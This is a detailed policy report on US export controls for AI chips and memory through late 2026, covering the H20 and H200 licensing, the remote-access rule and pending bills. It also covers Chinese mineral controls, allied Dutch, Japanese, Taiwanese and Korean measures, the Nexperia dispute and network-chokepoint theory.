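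Until December 2024, a Chinese company could still have a processor made at home and buy Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go beside it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended this by controlling HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the package also added two foreign direct product rules and aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. One rule reaches chipmaking equipment made abroad, and the other reaches goods bound for certain Chinese chip factories on the Entity List.

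The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applied to separate stacks but not to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

By January 2025, BIS had restricted exports of AI chips to China and several dozen other countries, but buyers elsewhere could often import as many as they wanted, and might pass them on or use them to serve Chinese customers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for exports to every country, with exceptions that depended on the country.

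Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive unlimited chips. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by giving the United States security commitments.

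Small orders had their own exception, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

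Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025. That week BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. But it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused trouble later.

### The H20, restricted and released

The TPP formula does not count memory, and Nvidia took advantage of that with the H20. The chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3,350. Its low arithmetic speed makes it poor at training, but it is quite good at inference because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly to answer a user's request.

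On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China its H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it began to do so, on the understanding that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales.

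The published thresholds stayed the same throughout, so anyone who read only the Commerce Control List would have concluded in March, May and September that the H20 could be freely exported to China. BIS restricted the chip through an "is informed" letter. Such a letter can be based on features that the list does not mention, and other companies cannot look it up.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

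BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory criterion to the published rules. It switched license applications for China and Macau to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the processor exchanges data with all its working memory, including HBM.

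BIS seems to have set these limits to fit products already on sale. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent under the new TPP limit. That limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement begins.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licensing for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the published thresholds; restricted by the April 2025 letter, with licences available since that August |
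| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

To qualify, the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips meant for American users. BIS did not mention memory production in the capacity condition, although memory was one of the two scarcest components in 2026. A memory shortage would still count if it delayed an American order.

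A volume cap limits the total TPP of each product shipped to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the total shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China up to 300,000. The cap grows only while Americans keep buying the chip, so it will level off as they move to newer ones. A chip made only for China has no American shipments, so its cap is zero and Nvidia could not use this route for a new H20.

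Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters that rely on it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

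The buyer has to explain how it screens its own customers and how it guards the building. If it plans to rent out the chips, the application must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military and intelligence users may not have access, even over a network. The buyer also needs BIS's approval to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the application does not name.

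This text does not mention the 25 per cent tariff, which President Trump imposed on imports of such chips in a separate proclamation. Chips that stay in the United States for purposes such as American data centres are exempt. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a data-centre contractor, lists the tariff among the conditions for sales to China. In practice the tariff works like one, because H200s are made by TSMC in Taiwan and those bound for China must enter the United States for testing, where they incur the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is easier to defend than an export charge.

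An exporter cannot avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that do not leave from the United States. It also kept that presumption for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in its own data centre in Malaysia.

### Chinese companies outside China

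In early 2026 some exporters doubted whether the Malaysian data centre needed a licence. BIS had created the licence requirement for restricted companies' overseas operations in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing this requirement.

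BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, wherever the company operates, according to Crowell & Moring's summary, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data-centre operators could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they had already installed.

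BIS had tried something similar with the Entity List in September 2025, when it issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation. Six weeks later it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could still rent access to them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The National Law Review article links these imports to data centres that served Chinese customers, though it says some of the chips may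 have gone on to China.

In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule is binding immediately, while the agency collects comments. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

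BIS regulated rental through export licences for the hardware, without banning rental itself. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. BIS will review applications case by case.

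The threshold looks enormous, but it is fairly low:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s or H200s fall just under the limit, and 758 exceed it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounded figure of "about 750." The number is 334 for the B200 and only 223 for the newer B300. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, fewer chips will be enough to exceed it as chips improve. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was more than twice as large.

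At peak speed, 758 H100s would take about five days to perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-3, and about 21 years to match the training of Grok 4. The rule therefore covers companies that rent a moderate number of chips to adapt existing models or serve them to customers, as well as those that train the largest models.

An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, but the rule counts "linked data centres" as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) defines these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. According to the law firm, the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the chips rented by unrelated customers. For example, two unrelated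 Chinese companies might each rent 400 H100s from one operator, giving each about 6.3 million TPP and the two together about 12.7 million.

The controls also apply when a restricted company uses an intermediary. BIS counts computing power that a data centre provides to an unrestricted customer if that customer uses it to train AI models for a restricted company, helps with the training, or supplies such a company with models. Exporters and data centres may therefore have to ask what their customers' customers are doing. If the data centre's operator does not want to tell the exporter, or does not know, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use, and the exporter has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

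The duty to obtain a licence continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Japan imports 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay in place, but BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. This applies even to an operator that took no part in the original import.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wished to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant", though WilmerHale think that BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies promptly and is still waiting on 17 February.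 BIS mentions only "future export restrictions".

An exemption covers computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that social media and online shopping companies may benefit.

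A larger omission is data centres inside the United States. Chips there have not been exported, so the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia.

### What BIS says the 2023 rule already meant

BIS also announced that much of this rental had been illegal for three years. The 2023 requirement covers chips exported "for an entity" that is a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now interprets those words to include chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS says the words always had this meaning and that companies in violation should report themselves.

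This reading depends on the Chinese customer's share of the data centre, while the new threshold depends on how much computing power it uses. In the Japanese example, the Chinese company rents 800 of 2,000 chips. That is over 12 million TPP but only 40 per cent of the data centre, so only the new control applies. If the company rented 600 of 1,000 chips instead, it would be using 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But it would also be using 60 per cent of the data centre, which BIS says has needed a licence since 2023.

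This is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice that computing services lay outside the regulations. BIS could reply that it was only ever regulating the shipment of the chip, not the service. That argument is reasonable for a data centre built for one Chinese customer, but weaker if the operator found the Chinese customer after the chips had arrived.

More broadly, WilmerHale question whether the 2018 Act gives BIS the power to impose every part of the new rule, since BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Licences for exports to a particular kind of user are a long-established tool. The requirement that existing data centres obtain a licence to keep serving their customers looks more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, as WilmerHale observe. But a challenge would be hard to bring, because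 the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the statute under which companies normally sue federal agencies.

### Added countries, and duties on chipmakers

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

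With these additions, most buyers in about 45 countries need a licence. The United Arab Emirates is one of them, but BIS presumes approval there and exempts some listed recipients. BIS could add other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with new licence requirements or restrictions on imports from their countries.

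The rule made it harder for foundries, the factories that make chips, to rebut the presumption that led TSMC to halt some Chinese orders. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry could rebut it by showing, for instance, that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). That route is now generally closed to designers with ties to China, the five added countries and certain others, unless BIS has approved or authorised them. The same applies to companies that package and test chips, since a packager can combine several less powerful chips into one powerful processor.

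A separate provision depends on a chip's designer rather than its destination. If the designer of a controlled AI chip is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry or packager needs a licence to deliver the chip anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight note that only designers from Taiwan or two groups of American partner countries can become authorised. Israel, which has a substantial chip design industry, is in neither group. If BIS has not approved an Israeli designer, TSMC may therefore need an American licence to deliver that designer's AI chips to a customer in Germany.

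The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and could still revise the text. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describes the rule as BIS first issued it and mentions no amendment.

### Bills in Congress

BIS sets all these thresholds by regulation and can change them without a vote in Congress. It raised the TPP level for case-by-case review in one document in January 2026, and it changed the treatment of the H20 without publishing a rule. Several bills would change this arrangement, though the one that has advanced furthest would give the executive branch more power.

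The Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubt about BIS's authority by letting it control remote use of chips directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law.

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final version, agreed that December, left it out. The supply certifications in the January 2026 rule serve part of the same purpose, but BIS can withdraw them.

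The AI OVERWATCH Act would constrain the executive more tightly by treating sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are.

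The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

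## How do other states use their place in the supply chain?

American power over AI chips comes from chip design and chipmaking machinery, while China's comes partly from metals. China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, and it dominates germanium refining. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China also produces about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and has about 85 per cent of the capacity to process them, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. Manufacturers need rare earths to make electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems.

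AI processors are mostly silicon, so a mineral embargo would probably hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers before it hurt Nvidia. The threat of one still puts pressure on the US government, which has to care about those industries too.

### Chinese mineral controls

China created the legal basis for its export controls years before using it. Allen and Goldston trace the effort to April 2018, when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers. In 2020, Xi Jinping told a Communist Party commission that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" so that it could retaliate by cutting off supplies. China passed its Export Control Law that year, and its 2024 regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) copied several American tools, including the Entity List.

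The mineral controls came in stages, and China has suspended only some of them.

| Introduced | Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter review of graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
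| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including on goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced the December 2024 ban the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. It announced the October 2025 controls ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation.

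Those October controls were China's version of the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export any item in which Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* adds that the rule also covered items made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths, and barred licences for military users. A German magnet factory could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to supply a French customer.

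President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and both governments backed down. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), China suspended the October controls and the ban on mineral exports to the United States, each for about a year, and the United States agreed to delay its ownership rule. This is the clearest case of China using its minerals to win relief from an American export control. The relief was narrow, since BIS left its chip thresholds unchanged and Trump said Nvidia's newest chips would still not go to China.

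Both suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, and China extended each by two months. It announced the extension for the October controls on 9 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later, the United States published its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet on 24 November the ministry also extended the suspension of the mineral ban. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted that the new expiry date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027.

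China's hold over minerals therefore didn't deter the remote access rule, and China didn't immediately use that hold in response. But the short extensions let China bring back its mineral controls within weeks if the truce fails, and foreign buyers still depend on Chinese officials for individual licences.

China has also made it riskier for foreign companies to obey American rules. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* describes two decrees from 2026. One allows the government to investigate and punish foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones. The other allows the justice ministry to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial, with fines and asset freezes for violators. A foreign supplier that stopped a delivery to satisfy BIS could in principle face penalties in China. Neither decree has detailed implementing rules yet, so the risk depends on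 how officials use them.

### China refuses to buy

China was also one of Nvidia's largest markets until recently, and it has used its position as a customer. In July 2025, just after the US government agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access or control) in the chip. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In August officials told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia halted production, leaving about 700,000 chips intended for China idle.

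The more powerful H200 met similar resistance. When Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, Chinese officials held emergency meetings. One proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January China reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. In March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said both governments had cleared sales and production was restarting (dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)).

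But by mid-May Nvidia had not delivered a single chip under the licences. The US government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States for testing.

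The first significant deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, together 5 per cent of the January approvals. China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planner, now had to approve every purchase. It wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* puts the total capacity of Hong Kong's data centres at about 581 megawatts and says a server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts.

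About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At 10 kilowatts per eight chips, they would need 750 megawatts, more than all the territory's data centres combined. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter ending 25 October, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports.

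For much of 2026, Chinese policy limited H200s in mainland China more tightly than US policy did. This seems to have put little pressure on the United States. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, but AI chips were scarce enough that the company kept growing quickly anyway. The policy makes more sense as protection for Huawei and other Chinese designers, which gain customers that might otherwise choose Nvidia.

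Protection leaves China with less computing power in the meantime. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server was selling in mainland China for about three times its price a year earlier. In a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and got 16,000. Beijing appears to have settled on a compromise in which companies may import limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

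### Which allies could copy the American controls?

American allies have weaker legal tools than the United States or China. Most built their export controls around international agreements to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The most important one for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, must all consent before it adds an item to its list. Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even when nobody obstructs it. The arrangement's founding text also rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

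To restrict chips or chipmaking machines sooner, a government has to use its own law. The table shows what Allen and Goldston found in March 2025.

| Government | Can it control goods without agreement in bodies like Wassenaar? | Can it blacklist foreign companies? | Can it control foreign-made goods, as the US does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, on grounds of public security | Only through EU sanctions | No |
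| Japan | Yes | Yes, over weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | No |
| South Korea | Probably, if a smaller group of partner countries also controls them | Yes, based on UN sanctions | No |
| Taiwan | Yes, and it has special limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these allies could therefore restrict at least some of the chips and machines that the United States restricts, but they can't apply those restrictions abroad. After Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, some Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. An American-style rule might have covered those factories.

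Allen and Goldston conclude that missing legal powers only partly explain why allies have lagged. The Netherlands and Japan eventually acted under laws they already had (Japan's dates from 1949), so they could have acted sooner. The analysts think it is open to debate whether the two countries hesitated because they lacked the will or because American diplomacy was poor.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

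The Netherlands stopped ASML's most advanced lithography machine from reaching China in 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry gave its own reasons in an internal memo, which it later released. The ministry warned that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. It also mentioned the "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner.

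After the American rule of October 2022, the Biden administration reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. In March 2023, both countries announced that they would require export licences for more kinds of chipmaking machine. Japan added 23 kinds and began enforcing its controls that July, and the Netherlands followed in September. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

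Both countries have since expanded their controls. The Netherlands extended its controls to more of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines in September 2024 and to measuring and testing equipment in April 2025. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor designs in September 2024, and proposed 21 more items in January 2025. China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to suppress its chip industry.

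Dutch and Japanese controls still differed from the American ones in several ways in early 2025. American engineers needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip factory, but Dutch and Japanese engineers did not. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had publicly blacklisted Chinese chip companies. The three-way deal also let Dutch and Japanese firms sell Chinese makers of chipmaking machines goods that American competitors could not. Officially, neither government's controls target China, and both governments assess licence applications individually, whereas BIS presumes that it will refuse many of the applications it receives. Around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 still went to China.

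These gaps annoy American companies, which lose sales to foreign rivals, and they are one reason members of Congress keep asking for more. The US government can also threaten to apply its own rules to allied companies. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 covered South Korean chipmaking equipment because BIS judged that South Korea lacked equivalent controls, but South Korea could be exempted if it adopted them.

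### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It has no role in advanced AI. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion).

The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. American officials later warned the Dutch government of further trouble unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs, in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its ownership rule, which would have covered Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch economy minister took control of the company's major decisions under a law on the availability of goods. He cited security of supply, and the government was also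 concerned about how Zhang ran the company. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang in October and placed almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. This was effective because Nexperia sent wafers from Europe to that plant to be finished as chips, so Europe could run out of chips even while it made the wafers. The block affected Japanese and German carmakers that had no part in the dispute. Honda halted production of some cars, Nissan cut output at two factories, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to Jacobs and The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

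China lifted its ban after Trump and Xi met in Busan, and in November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. Jacobs says this returned Nexperia to its Chinese owner, but the court's separate measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control. Supplies did not return to normal either, because Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which it accused of ignoring instructions and refusing to pay.

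A year later the company had in effect split in two. Its Chinese arm found other wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports an executive's claim at a product launch that the arm reached mass production in under eleven months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* also reports that the Chinese arm was approving domestic wafer suppliers and producing chips. The court freeze bars the Dutch parent from selling its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.

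On the Dutch side, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw its Chinese lawsuit, with penalties of up to €300 million (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The officials the court put in charge plan to ask investors about buying a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

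China's export ban worked quickly and probably helped persuade the Dutch minister to back down, but it did not give Wingtech its company back. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and the Netherlands lost most of its influence over a factory that had depended on Dutch wafers.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's leaders see TSMC as protection. Former president Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that countries that need Taiwanese chips have a reason to help defend the island, and that China has a reason not to attack it. Taiwan therefore tries to keep the technology at home as well as away from China.

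Taiwan has limited its chipmakers' investment in China since 2002. In 2022 it put the technology for making chips at 14 nanometres and below on a list of protected national technologies, and required people who work with such technologies to get approval before visiting China. Chinese companies have found ways around these restrictions. A Taiwanese research institute reported in 2024 that Bitmain, a Chinese company, had hired engineers in Taiwan to design controlled AI chips remotely.

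Taiwan also restricts what TSMC may do in friendly countries. Under a policy officials have described as "N-2", a factory abroad should be at least two generations behind the best process in Taiwan. TSMC's 4-nanometre factory in Arizona meets this standard because the company now makes 2-nanometre chips at home. The policy preserves Taiwan's "silicon shield", but it conflicts with the American aim of making the most advanced chips in the United States.

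When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, no American ally had publicly blacklisted China's AI and chip companies. That June, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own entity list. TSMC had already cut off Huawei in 2020 under American rules, and Huawei's revenue fell by 23 per cent between 2019 and 2021. The Taiwanese listing matters more for smaller suppliers of materials, equipment and factory services.

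South Korea has more leverage than it has been willing to use. Its companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, but about 60 per cent of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022. Some of those customers were foreign companies, such as Apple, that assemble products there. Samsung and SK Hynix have also invested more than $20 billion in Chinese factories. A Korean embargo would put those sales and factories at risk. By early 2025 South Korea had not joined the Dutch and Japanese controls, although an August 2024 amendment to its trade law could let it do so.

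The factories also give the United States leverage over the Korean companies, because the plants need American equipment and parts. BIS used to give the companies standing permission to import these, but at the end of 2025 it replaced that with approval for a year at a time. Samsung and SK Hynix must now plan factories that run for decades without knowing whether BIS will renew their licences each year.

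### Malaysia and the Gulf states

Malaysia and the Gulf states make none of the scarce parts of an AI chip. They offer land, electricity and, in the Gulf, a lot of money. They also need American approval to fill their data centres with Nvidia chips, so they have much less leverage than Taiwan or the Netherlands. If Malaysia turned away a shipment of chips, Nvidia could sell it elsewhere.

Malaysia has tried to show that it can police the chip trade itself. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. This did not satisfy the US government, which added Malaysia and four other countries to its licensing rules in November 2026. Malaysian data-centre operators with large Chinese customers may now have to give up either those customers or access to new chips.

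The United Arab Emirates got better terms by siding with the United States earlier. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states also have leverage because they can pay for very large data centres and have promised to invest heavily in the United States. But the chips arrive in batches over several years, and BIS can attach new conditions to each licence.

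## When does a state apply pressure, and when does it hold back?

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20, which was then the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally buy. Eleven months later his administration made it harder for Chinese companies to rent H200s abroad. The supply chain had changed little in between, so American control over it cannot by itself explain both decisions.

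### Hubs and the states that control them

Political scientists often explain this kind of power with a theory of economic networks. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that many networks grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can watch the money, data or goods that must pass through it (the "panopticon effect") and can shut rivals out (the "chokepoint effect").

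One of their two case studies is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The other case is the internet, where American agencies could learn a great deal from traffic passing through the country, but the government had fewer means of cutting off foreign users.

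Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub to apply pressure only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to do so. The Netherlands has ASML, but Dutch export law does not cover goods made abroad. American law does, and BIS enforces it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips combines the two effects by restricting access and making suppliers report to BIS on who receives certain chips.

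The theory explains which states can apply pressure better than it explains when they will. It also covers denial more fully than threats. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints and industrial policy, mentions later economic models in which a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to win concessions. A state that wants concessions may do best if it never has to carry out the threat, since a rival it has already cut off has less to lose.

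### Five conditions for pressure

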